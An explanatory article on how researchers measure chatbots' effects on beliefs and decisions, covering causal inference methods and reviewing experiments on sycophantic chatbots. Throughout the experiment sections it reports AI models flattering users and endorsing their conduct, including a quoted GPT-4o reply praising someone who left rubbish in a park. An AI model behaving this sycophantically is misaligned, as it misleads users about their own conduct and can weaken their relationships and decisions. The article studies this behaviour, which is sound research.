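# How researchers measure the effects of AI chatbots on people's beliefs and decisions

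## What it means for a chatbot to change a belief or a decision

AI chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and others include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever a user types. People use chatbots to draft emails and fix code, but also to ask whether a rumour is true, whether to apologise to a sister, or whether a pain in the side needs a doctor. More than a billion people now use such tools, according to estimates cited in Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026).

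At that scale, even a small effect on people's opinions or behavior would matter. Chatbots are said to talk users out of conspiracy theories, flatter them into quarrels, and feed their delusions. Some of these claims rest on large experiments and others on a handful of newspaper stories. The stories are weak evidence because people change their minds all the time, so a change after a conversation may not have been caused by it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a study of false beliefs in conversations with chatbots, acknowledges that in the most alarming cases, existing evidence had not ruled out that users' delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote. Measuring a chatbot's effect therefore means finding out what users would have believed or done otherwise.

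### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Suppose Ana spends an evening asking a chatbot whether her employer secretly reads her messages. The next morning, she rates her confidence that her employer does at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. This rating is Y(1), her outcome with the chatbot. Y(0) is the rating she would have given if she had spent the evening without it. The effect on Ana is Y(1) − Y(0). If Y(0) is 60, the conversation raised her confidence by 10 points. If Y(0) is 70, it had no effect on her confidence.

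Statisticians call the two numbers potential outcomes. *Answering Causal Questions Using Observational Data* (2021), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, explains that researchers can observe only one of them and never the other, which is called the counterfactual. Ana's rating from the day before cannot substitute for the counterfactual. She may have brooded overnight, heard something from a colleague, or thought harder about the matter simply because a researcher asked her to rate it.

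Researchers therefore estimate the average effect over many people, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], instead of the effect on Ana alone. Here E stands for the mean across a population. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], so researchers can estimate the two averages from different people.

An average effect can hide large effects on individuals. In *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, Hernán and Robins (2020) describe an imaginary family of 20 in which a heart transplant would kill six members and save six others, so its average effect is zero. A chatbot that talked some users out of a false belief and an equal number into it would also have an average effect of zero.

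### What a study has to name

"The effect of chatbots on beliefs" becomes a defined quantity only when researchers specify the chatbot, the alternative, the people, the outcome and the period. Hernán and Robins make the same point about "the causal effect of aspirin", which they call meaningless until someone specifies the contrast, such as 150 mg by mouth every day for five years against no aspirin.

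"Chatbot use" covers many different treatments. Two products may differ in their underlying model, in the hidden instructions their makers give them, or in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user. People also use the same product for very different purposes. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no association between overall use of generative AI and depressive symptoms after adjusting for other characteristics. But students who used it to search for information or to translate reported somewhat fewer symptoms, and those who used it for writing help or companionship reported somewhat more. These associations may not be effects, but they show how a single measure of use can hide opposite associations for different purposes.

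What the chatbot is compared with matters just as much, and people forget it more easily. Without the chatbot, Ana might have phoned a friend, searched the web, or gone to bed. The comparison could also be between two versions of the chatbot, one that agrees with her and one that pushes back. *The Dynamics of Delusion* points out that replies endorsing a delusion do not by themselves demonstrate harm relative to other replies, because the obvious substitute, contradicting the person, often fails too.

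An effect measured in students who rarely use chatbots may not generalize well to someone who talks to one every night. The definition also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own use. If Ana's husband consults a chatbot about their marriage, her beliefs may shift even if she never uses it. Where such spillovers are common, researchers must also report who else was using the chatbot.

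To measure a change in belief, researchers have to express the belief as a number. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, an AI tool summarized each participant's own theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0% to 100% before and after the chat. They were instructed to rate the theory and ignore the quality of the summary. A decision is simpler to record, since a person either files a complaint or doesn't, but it may come weeks later and outside the setting of a questionnaire. The definition of a change should also include the time period, because an effect present five minutes after a chat may have vanished or grown by the following month.

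These choices define the estimand, the exact effect a study aims to measure. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article in the *American Sociological Review*, argues that every quantitative study should state its estimand in terms that make sense outside any statistical model. Researchers can test whether they have done this by describing the randomized trial they would run if they could, including who may enter, what each group does, and when follow-up starts and ends. Hernán and Robins recommend this test for studies without an experiment. If nobody can describe the trial, the question is probably too vague to have a numerical answer.

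### A chatbot that does nothing

Imagine 1,000 people and a chatbot that has no effect on whether they hold a particular false belief. Of these people, 20% are distressed. Distress makes people use the chatbot more, so 40% of the distressed are heavy users, compared with 10% of the rest. Distress also makes the false belief more common, so 50% of the distressed hold it, compared with 20% of the rest, whether they use the chatbot or not.

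| | Heavy users | Heavy users who hold the belief | Others | Others who hold the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed (200) | 80 | 40 | 120 | 60 |
| Not distressed (800) | 80 | 16 | 720 | 144 |
| Everyone (1,000) | 160 | 56 (35%) | 840 | 204 (about 24%) |

A survey of this population would find the false belief in 35% of heavy users and about 24% of everyone else. A large enough sample would clearly detect this gap of nearly 11 percentage points, but the gap exists only because half of the heavy users are distressed, compared with one in seven of the others.

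The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sets out the general formula. Write D = 1 for heavy users and D = 0 for the others. Then the raw gap between them splits into two parts:

raw gap = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + ( E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0] )

The vertical bar means "among". The first part is the effect on the heavy users. The part in brackets is selection bias, the difference that would exist between the groups even if nobody used the chatbot. A survey measures only the sum of the two. In the invented population, the effect is 0 and all 11 points are selection bias.

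### Confounding and reverse causation

Distress is a confounder in this example because it affects both chatbot use and the outcome, which creates a link between them that is not an effect of the chatbot. A researcher who had measured distress could correct for this by comparing people with similar levels of it. Half of the distressed people and a fifth of the others hold the belief, whether or not they are heavy users, so the gap between heavy users and everyone else disappears within each group. But this correction works only for confounders that have been measured well, and Hernán and Robins stress that no amount of data on other characteristics can confirm that no confounder is missing.

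In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 and gave them a screening questionnaire for early signs of psychosis. Among those who had ever used generative AI, 22.0% of the group with elevated scores used a chatbot several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the group with low scores. A comparison of odd beliefs among heavy and light users would therefore start with groups that differ in their risk of psychosis.

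Confounding can also hide an effect or make it appear reversed. In an example from Hernán and Robins, aspirin halves the risk of death, yet people who take it die more often than people who don't, because doctors give it mostly to patients at high risk.

Reverse causation, in which the outcome drives chatbot use, is a separate source of error. Someone already convinced that an employer is spying on them has a reason to discuss it at length with a chatbot, and a survey the next day will record both the conviction and the heavy use. Causation may also run both ways. Hedrih describes a 12-month study of adults in four countries in which loneliness seemed to lead people to use chatbots for company, and that use seemed to make them lonelier.

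Large samples do not help with either error. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily users of AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. They adjusted for age, gender, education, income and several other factors, and found that social media use did not explain the link. They still concluded that the results were equally consistent with AI use causing depression and with depression causing AI use, and that an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, which they had not measured, might explain both. The same limitation applies to nearly every survey that compares users with non-users at a single point in time.

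### What random assignment does

If a coin toss instead decides which half of the 1,000 people get the chatbot, regardless of what they would have chosen, each group of 500 should contain about 100 distressed people and 400 others. About 130 people in each group, or 26%, will then hold the false belief. The gap disappears even though the researcher never measured distress or even thought of it.

Random assignment removes confounding because a coin toss is unrelated to people's existing characteristics, measured or not. It also removes reverse causation because the toss comes first and determines who gets the chatbot, so beliefs cannot cause chatbot use. In the formula above, the selection bias in brackets becomes zero on average, and the raw gap is the effect.

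Random assignment balances the groups only on average, so chance can put 112 distressed people in one group and 88 in the other. If the chatbot had no effect, a trial of this size would still quite often show a gap of two or three points between the groups, and about one time in twenty a gap of more than five. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval around each estimate, a range calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect. A trial of 1,000 people that finds "no significant effect" on a yes-or-no belief may have missed an effect of three points. Attrition, the loss of participants before the final measurement, can also distort the results. If distressed people drop out of one group more than the other, the groups are no longer comparable, and a larger sample will not fix this.

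Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about what was randomly assigned. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks, and researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to a type of conversation. Those conditions made no significant difference to loneliness. Heavier daily use was associated with more loneliness, according to MIT Media Lab's *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier*, but participants chose how long to chat. That correlation is therefore no better evidence of causation than one from a survey, even though it comes from a randomized experiment.

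### Effects in standard deviations

Studies measure beliefs on different scales, such as 0 to 100, 1 to 7, or a sum of questionnaire items. To compare results, researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. If confidence ratings have an SD of 25 points, a chatbot that moves the average by 5 points has an effect of 0.2 SD. On a bell curve, that would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

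Standard deviations (SD) can also express differences between groups that are not effects. In Buck and Maheux's survey, people who used chatbots several times a day scored 9.04 points higher on the psychosis questionnaire than less frequent users. The standard deviation within the groups was about 17 points, so the difference was 0.54 SD. That is sizeable, but it doesn't show whether chatbot use raised the scores or people with higher scores used chatbots more.

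The size of an effect in standard deviations (SD) depends partly on how much people's answers vary. A five-point shift is 0.2 SD in a varied population with an SD of 25, but 0.5 SD in a group with similar answers and an SD of 10. An effect of 0.2 SD in the first population could mean that everybody shifted by 5 points or that one person in ten shifted by 50, and a policymaker worried about delusions mostly needs to know which.

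### When people do not do as assigned

Outside a laboratory, researchers can rarely make anyone use a chatbot, but they can offer access to one. Suppose they randomly split 2,000 people into two equal groups and offer free access to only one group. In that group, 40% use the chatbot, while 10% of the other group find one anyway. At the end, average confidence in some claim is 52.4 in the group offered access and 50.0 in the other.

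The 2.4-point difference is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being offered the chatbot, whether or not people used it. Because the offer was randomized, this estimate is free of selection bias. It is useful to a hospital or school that can only offer the chatbot, but it understates the effect on people who accept the offer. This can be badly misleading when researchers study harms, because a dangerous product will look nearly safe if few people use it.

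Comparing the 40% who used the chatbot with everybody who did not loses the benefit of randomization, because people chose for themselves whether to use it. Such comparisons are common even in medicine. The Academy cites a review of two leading journals in which 49 of 98 trials included this kind of analysis or a closely related one.

A better route starts from how people respond to the offer. Some would use the chatbot either way; they are the 10% who turn up in the group without an offer. Some, the 60% who ignore the offer, would not use it either way. For both sorts the offer changes nothing about their use, so it should change nothing about their beliefs. That leaves the 30% who use the chatbot only because of the offer. Researchers call them compliers, and the entire intention-to-treat effect must come from them:

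intention-to-treat effect = share of compliers × average effect on compliers

The share of compliers is simply the rise in use that the offer caused, 40% − 10% = 30%. Dividing gives

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ rise in use = 2.4 ÷ 0.30 = 8 points

Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens worked out in the 1990s when this division is valid. The offer must be assigned at random, or in a way that is as good as random, and it must affect people only by getting them to use the chatbot. If the invitation alone moved everyone's confidence by 1 point, by making them think harder about the claim, the intention-to-treat effect would be too high by 1 point and the complier effect by 3.3 points, because the division magnifies error and statistical noise in the same proportion as the effect.

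The last condition is that the offer makes nobody use the chatbot less. Suppose 30% of people use it because of the offer and gain 4 points of confidence, while another 10% would have used it on their own and gained 15 points, but decide not to because an institution is promoting it. The intention-to-treat effect is then 0.3 × 4 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.3, so the offer appears to lower confidence even though using the chatbot raises it for everyone who does so. The offer must also change the overall rate of use, because the estimate is divided by that change.

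Even when all this holds, the estimate applies only to compliers, the people who use a chatbot only if they are offered one. Angrist used the Vietnam draft lottery to estimate how military service affected later earnings, but most of those who served were volunteers who would have gone whatever their number, so he could not estimate the effect on them. Similarly, offering people a chatbot provides little evidence about its effect on enthusiasts who would have used one anyway, and regulators may care most about that group.

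### Right for the study, right elsewhere

In 1957, the psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished between internal and external validity. A study has internal validity if its answer is right for the people and conditions studied, and external validity if that answer also holds elsewhere. A well-run randomized experiment in which paid volunteers spend ten minutes discussing a set topic with one chatbot may have excellent internal validity. But randomization doesn't show whether the result would hold for someone who turns to a different chatbot late at night to talk about their own marriage.

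Evidence on chatbots comes from four kinds of study, each with different strengths and weaknesses. Survey experiments, such as *Just the Facts*, randomly assign recruited participants a task inside a questionnaire, which gives researchers tight control over the comparison but makes the setting artificial. Field experiments use random assignment in ordinary life or a working institution. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) randomized whether a chatbot was offered in a hospital. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomized whether existing users were paid to stop for a time, a design called a deactivation experiment. Platform logs, a company's records of conversations and use on its own service, capture what people really type, but not what the same people would have believed without the chatbot. Natural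 experiments rely on an outside event, such as a ban or an outage, that changes access for reasons unrelated to the users studied. Without random assignment, the researcher has to argue that the groups are comparable.

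## Advice about personal conflicts: from written scenarios to live chats

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel are usually deciding whether to apologise, wait, or break off contact. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how that decision changes when the chatbot takes the user's side. They first measured how often chatbots do this, then ran three survey experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

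### How often chatbots side with the user

The researchers gave 11 language models three sets of text that people had posted online. The first was 3,027 requests for advice, each with a reply from a Reddit user or a professional columnist. The second was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users judge who was at fault. The verdict in all 2,000 was that the poster was at fault. The third was 6,560 sentences describing questionable acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

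For the advice requests and the questionable acts, OpenAI's model GPT-4o sorted the replies, and the researchers calculated

action endorsement rate = replies that affirm the user's action ÷ (replies that affirm it + replies that do not)

The models' average rate was about 87% on the advice requests, compared with 39% for the human advisers. Their average was 47% on the questionable acts. On the forum posts, where the models could answer only with a verdict, they cleared the poster 51% of the time. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch after finding no bins in a park. A human commenter explained that parks omit bins so that visitors will take their rubbish home. GPT-4o told the poster, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable."

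Tossing a coin would also clear half of the forum's posters, so the 51% alone doesn't show whether the models were flattering users or judging poorly. The endorsement rate leaves out every reply that took no clear side. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that this removed 79% of GPT-4o's replies to the advice requests and 69% of the human ones. The exclusion was reasonable, because two human annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether a reply affirmed the user or not, but only 49% of the time once "implicitly affirming" and "neutral" were also options. When all replies are counted, all but two models still explicitly endorsed users more often than humans did.

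### Reading a verdict on an imagined quarrel

High endorsement rates show how chatbots respond, but not whether their replies affect people. To find out, Cheng and colleagues began with vignettes, short written scenarios that participants imagine themselves in. They picked four forum posts in which the human verdict was against the poster and GPT-4o's was in the poster's favor. In one, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, cries for the rest of the holiday.

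Each of 804 participants read one scenario and one randomly assigned AI reply. The sycophantic reply to the expectant father included the line "You handled the situation as cautiously as possible", while the other reply included "Your actions were poorly thought out". Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the scenario and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had been in the right. They also rated three statements about repairing the relationship: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The average of these three ratings is the measure of willingness to repair.

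People who read the sycophantic reply were less willing to repair the relationship. When replies had a neutral tone, their willingness was 1.34 points lower than the other group's (β = −1.34, 95% CI −1.65 to −1.03). Half of the participants read a friendlier version that opened with phrases like "Hey there", but tone did not significantly affect either outcome. Averaged over both tones, the gap in willingness was 1.45 points, or 28% of the other group's score.

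In a second experiment with 801 people, researchers reused the neutral-toned replies but told half of the participants that a person had written them. This half rated the adviser as more trustworthy, but the replies influenced both groups about equally.

### Discussing a real one

In the third experiment, participants talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. To qualify, they had to recall a conflict "very similar" to one of four examples, such as a partner's annoyance about a secret visit to an ex's art show. This requirement excluded 881 of the 1,713 people recruited. The final 800 chatted for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that researchers had instructed to either approve or disapprove of the user's conduct.

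The differences were in the same direction but smaller. Participants who talked with the sycophantic chatbot were 10% less willing to repair the conflict (β = −0.49, from −0.75 to −0.22).

| Experiment | Participants | Difference in feeling in the right | Difference in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Vignette, supposed author varied | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
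| Live chat about own conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

Dividing each difference by its percentage gives the approximate group averages, which help explain the gap between the formats. People who got sycophantic replies rated themselves about equally right in the first vignette experiment (5.3) and in the live chats (5.2). People who got critical replies rated themselves 3.3 for the imagined conflict but 4.2 for their own, so criticism seems to have swayed them less when it concerned their own behavior. Willingness to repair differed mainly among people who got sycophantic replies, averaging about 3.7 for the imagined conflict and 4.4 for the real one, perhaps because people who have to face a friend again want to make peace even after being told they did nothing wrong.

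Other explanations are just as plausible. Vignette readers know only a paragraph of facts, so they have little else to weigh against a confident verdict, whereas people in a real conflict remember the history and may have apologised months ago. The conflicts also differed. The forum had condemned the posters in all four vignettes, while the researchers sought ambiguous and fairly mild disputes for the live chats. Because the researchers did not randomly assign people to a format, the study cannot show how much each difference contributed. Researchers could test the effect of format directly by collecting real conflicts and randomly assigning some people to discuss their own and others to read about a stranger's.

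### Flattery compared with criticism

Researchers instructed the sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the comparison chatbot to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They told both to stay polite and not to suggest an apology unless the user asked about one. Describing the result as a fall in willingness to repair therefore means a fall relative to a chatbot told to find the user in the wrong.

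The data don't show how much of the half-point difference in people's willingness came from flattery lowering it and how much from criticism raising it. If a neutral chatbot would have left willingness at 4.4, as the sycophantic one did, then flattery had no effect and criticism raised it by half a point. If a neutral chatbot would have left it at 4.9, the whole difference came from flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. They also had no group without a chatbot.

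The contrast is still informative about existing products. When the researchers gave the participants' conversations to the ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, both models endorsed users about as often as the sycophantic chatbot did. The experiment therefore roughly compares existing products with a chatbot that endorses users much less often.

Besides approving of the user more, the sycophantic chatbot raised the other person's point of view far less often than the critical one, in fewer than 10% of its messages. Perhaps praise makes people less willing to apologise, or they need a reminder that somebody else was hurt. Testing a chatbot that approved of the user but also described the other person's feelings would help to separate these explanations.

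It is also unclear how many of the live participants owed anybody an apology. A crowd had at least judged who was at fault in the vignettes, but the live chats included only one party's account, and some participants who became less willing to apologise may have been right.

### Stated intentions and the wish to please

All of the ratings record what people said they should do. The measure closest to actual behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the vignette. After reading a critical reply, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box, but nobody received these messages. Participants were also asked to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which encouraged them to repeat the verdict they had just read.

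Participants may also guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. The risk is clear here because the chatbot said who was at fault, and participants then gave their impression of the chatbot before answering who was at fault themselves. Each person saw only one kind of reply, so they couldn't see the contrast, but some may still have thought they were supposed to go along with the chatbot.

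Researchers can test for demand effects by revealing the hypothesis to a random subset of participants and checking whether the results change. Mummolo and Peterson did this in *Demand effects in survey experiments* (2019), repeating five political science designs with more than 12,000 participants. The estimated effects stayed the same, and even paying participants to answer as the researchers expected did not reliably change them. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, raises a less reassuring explanation, that online participants may be too inattentive to act on what they learn about a study's purpose. Such inattention seems less likely in people who have just spent eight rounds discussing their own quarrel.

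A second test produces demand effects on purpose. Researchers tell one random group that they expect high answers and another that they expect low ones. The difference between the groups' answers limits how much participants' wish to please the researchers could bias the results. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) reports bounds averaging 0.13 SD across 11 standard tasks. The confidence interval in the live-chat experiment implies an SD of about 1.9 points for willingness to repair, so the difference of 0.49 points is roughly 0.26 SD. A bias of 0.13 SD would account for half of that difference, but only about a fifth of the difference in how much participants felt they were in the right, which is around 0.6 SD. None of the 11 tasks was a conversation with a chatbot, so the comparison is only a guide.

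A later experiment comes closer to testing whether participants were just giving the answers they thought researchers wanted. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict of their own with the sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner above the chat that revealed much of the hypothesis: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." They trusted the chatbot's morals 0.18 SD less, but their sense of being right and their willingness to repair the relationship did not change significantly. If participants had mainly been trying to give the expected answers, the warning should have changed those two measures as well. The evidence is not conclusive, because the confidence interval includes a drop of almost 0.2 SD in feeling right and every participant used the sycophantic chatbot.

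### Three weeks with a neutral comparison

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added the neutral chatbot that had been missing. GPT-4o wrote a reply without any instruction about whose side to take, and a second pass removed any validating language. The researchers used this chatbot in a series of five studies with 3,075 participants.

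In the first study, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would hope for, and they valued understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI. In the second, 391 others discussed a personal problem with a chatbot. Those with the sycophantic version reported more of both than those with the neutral one, by 0.54 SD for emotional support and 0.73 SD for validation, but they did not find its information significantly more useful.

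In the third study, 592 people discussed a problem with a chatbot once, then imagined taking it to a specific friend, relative or partner. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through (0.26 SD). Because the conversation with that person was imagined, these results have the same weakness as other hypothetical answers.

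In the fourth study, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, and followed them for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as dropping a friend or neglecting sleep, so the effects may be larger than for an ordinary mix of questions.

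Participants in every chatbot group rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from the people close to them. They still preferred humans, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (0.19 SD). A smaller gap could mean that the chatbot became more appealing, that friends became less appealing, or both. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a 28-day trial of daily conversations with ChatGPT, participants answered separate questions about whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a human to discuss personal issues. According to the paper, AI support shifts preferences even when people have not chosen it.

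The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with real-life social contact, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (0.20 SD). The groups did not differ detectably in time spent with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human company seemed less satisfying because the chatbot made people feel almost as understood. Their statistical analysis fits this explanation, but participants were not randomly assigned to feel understood, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the difference in satisfaction. Testing whether people's social lives improve when they stop using chatbots requires a deactivation experiment.

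In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They more often said they chose it because it understood them best than because it gave the most useful advice.

The most relevant result for quarrels comes from an additional experiment with 1,099 people, reported in a footnote. A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This makes it more plausible that criticism produced a good part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found. It does not settle the matter, because people can decide not to apologise even if they don't blame the other person more.

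### From intentions to reported acts

The next step is to ask people what they did after the chat. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that did this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, 2,302 British adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. About 95% returned for the follow-up two to three weeks later.

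Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% reported following the chatbot's advice, as did 70.5% of those who had talked about relationships. The more strongly people said, straight after the chat, that they intended to follow the advice, the more likely they were to report having done so. This gives some support to measuring intentions, as Cheng and colleagues did, but each person gave both answers and may have wanted to appear consistent. Luettgau and colleagues warn that faulty memory and a wish to look good could have affected the reports.

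In the control group, whose members chatted about hobbies, 59.5% also reported following advice, 16 percentage points less than the 75.6% in the treatment group. Although people were randomly assigned to the groups, this difference is not the share whose behavior the chatbot changed, because the two groups received different advice. Someone the chatbot told to call her brother might have called him anyway. To measure the effect on phone calls, researchers would have to count them in both groups, including calls by people who never received that suggestion.

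The researchers also randomized whether the chatbot had access to the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers, so this comparison comes closer to isolating a cause. Access raised reported advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%. The researchers did not randomize sycophancy. A computer rating of how sycophantic each conversation was showed no clear link with following the advice, although more flattery was associated with more advice-following in an exploratory analysis.

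Following advice does not necessarily make people better off. Immediately afterwards, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, scoring 0.09 lower on the study's combined measure of well-being. By the follow-up, there was no detectable difference between the groups.

### What these experiments can establish about conflicts

The live-chat experiment gives good evidence that a chatbot's stance affects how people judge a quarrel and what they say they should do about it, at least for a few minutes. This can help a company choose between a flattering and a critical style. But the experiment had no neutral chatbot and nobody checked who apologised, so a regulator can't use it to estimate how many apologies flattery prevents.

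A trial could recruit people in the middle of a dispute, record what they intend to do, and then randomly assign them to talk with a sycophantic, neutral or critical chatbot. A few weeks later, researchers would ask both parties what had happened. They could use the other party's answers to check the participant's account and to see whether the conversation had affected that person too.

Such a trial would have to be large. If half of the people who used a neutral chatbot went on to apologise, a trial with 400 people per group, as in the live-chat experiment, would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about ten percentage points. Detecting a five-point difference with the same reliability would take nearly 1,600 people per group.

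## Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

The experiments on quarrels mostly compared one chatbot with another, but Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared people who used an ordinary chatbot with people who decided alone. The chatbot tended to take its users' side, yet they ended up further from their first inclination than the people without one.

### Ten decisions each

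In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. Conlon and Schwardmann took the set from an earlier project, so they could not pick tasks that suited a particular result. In one task, people chose how much of $3 to send to a stranger. The stranger would receive double the amount sent, but there was a 10% chance that the money would be lost. In others, they estimated a taxpayer's bill, split money between a savings account and a share fund, or rated a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Most tasks paid real money, often a bonus of up to $3.

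After reading a task, participants pressed one of two buttons to show which way they leaned, such as "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount". They were then randomly assigned to one of three conditions for that task. In about a third of the tasks, they went straight to their final decision. In another third, they first talked for two and a half to four minutes with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2, with instructions meant to mimic ChatGPT. In the rest, the chatbot was also instructed to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide". Everyone went through all three conditions, on different tasks. Each chat began with a ready-made message that stated the task and the participant's leaning, so the chatbot had something to agree with from the start. Participants could edit this message.

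To check how sycophantic the chatbots were, the researchers listed arguments for each side of every decision and had another AI model mark which ones came up in each conversation. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and the more sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the ready-made messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All favored users' leanings on average, but about three quarters did so less than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none did so as much as the more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot is therefore a fair stand-in for existing products. Companies could make a chatbot as sycophantic as the other one but have not.

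### The gap between people who leaned up and down

If a chatbot encouraged generous people to send more and stingy people to send less, a simple average could show no effect. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore measured divergence, the gap in average final choices between people who first leaned up and people who first leaned down. The effect of a chatbot is the change in this gap compared with no chat:

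change in gap = (leaning up, chat − leaning up, no chat) − (leaning down, chat − leaning down, no chat)

Suppose that without a chat, people who lean toward generosity send $2.00 and the others send $1.00. After a chat, they send $1.90 and $1.10. The gap shrinks from $1.00 to $0.80, a change of −$0.20, so the chat has brought the groups closer together. A positive change would mean that it had driven them apart. People stated their leaning before they were randomly assigned to a condition, so the chatbot could not affect which leaning they stated.

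Participants gave their choices in dollars, hours or percentages, so the researchers divided each choice by the standard deviation of choices in the same task among people who had no chat.

| Compared with no chat | Arguments supporting the user's leaning | People who leaned up | People who leaned down | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | −0.11 SD | +0.10 SD | −0.22 SD |
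| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | −0.01 SD | +0.02 SD | −0.03 SD |

Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 SD, so the ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of it. The estimated gap was narrower in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee, showed even weak evidence of widening. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about the same, with a confidence interval from a narrowing of 0.10 SD to a widening of 0.04 SD. The extra sycophancy removed most of the narrowing, but it didn't push people further apart than they would have been without a chat.

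The 0.22 SD estimate is probably somewhat too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, such as paying to vote or not. Most people follow their leaning in such tasks, so almost anything that disrupts their choices, including confusion, will narrow the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these three tasks with people's certainty about which option was best, the estimated narrowing fell to 0.13 SD.

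They also asked people how sure they were that the right answer lay on one side of a set threshold, for example that they should send more than $1.50. The ordinary chatbot did not significantly narrow the gap on this measure (0.05 SD). People may have given less extreme answers without doubting that they were leaning in the right direction.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, reached mostly through mailing lists for experimental economics, decision research and human-computer interaction, and asked what would happen if the chatbot was sycophantic. While 82.3% predicted that it would widen the gap, only 10.0% predicted a narrowing as large as the one observed. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that drawing attention to sycophancy before asking for the prediction may have made the experts more pessimistic.

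### How a flattering adviser can still inform

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot narrowed the gap because it told people things they had not considered. Although it favored the user's side, 38% of its arguments were for the other side. In tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller. The gap also narrowed more when the chatbot stated more facts.

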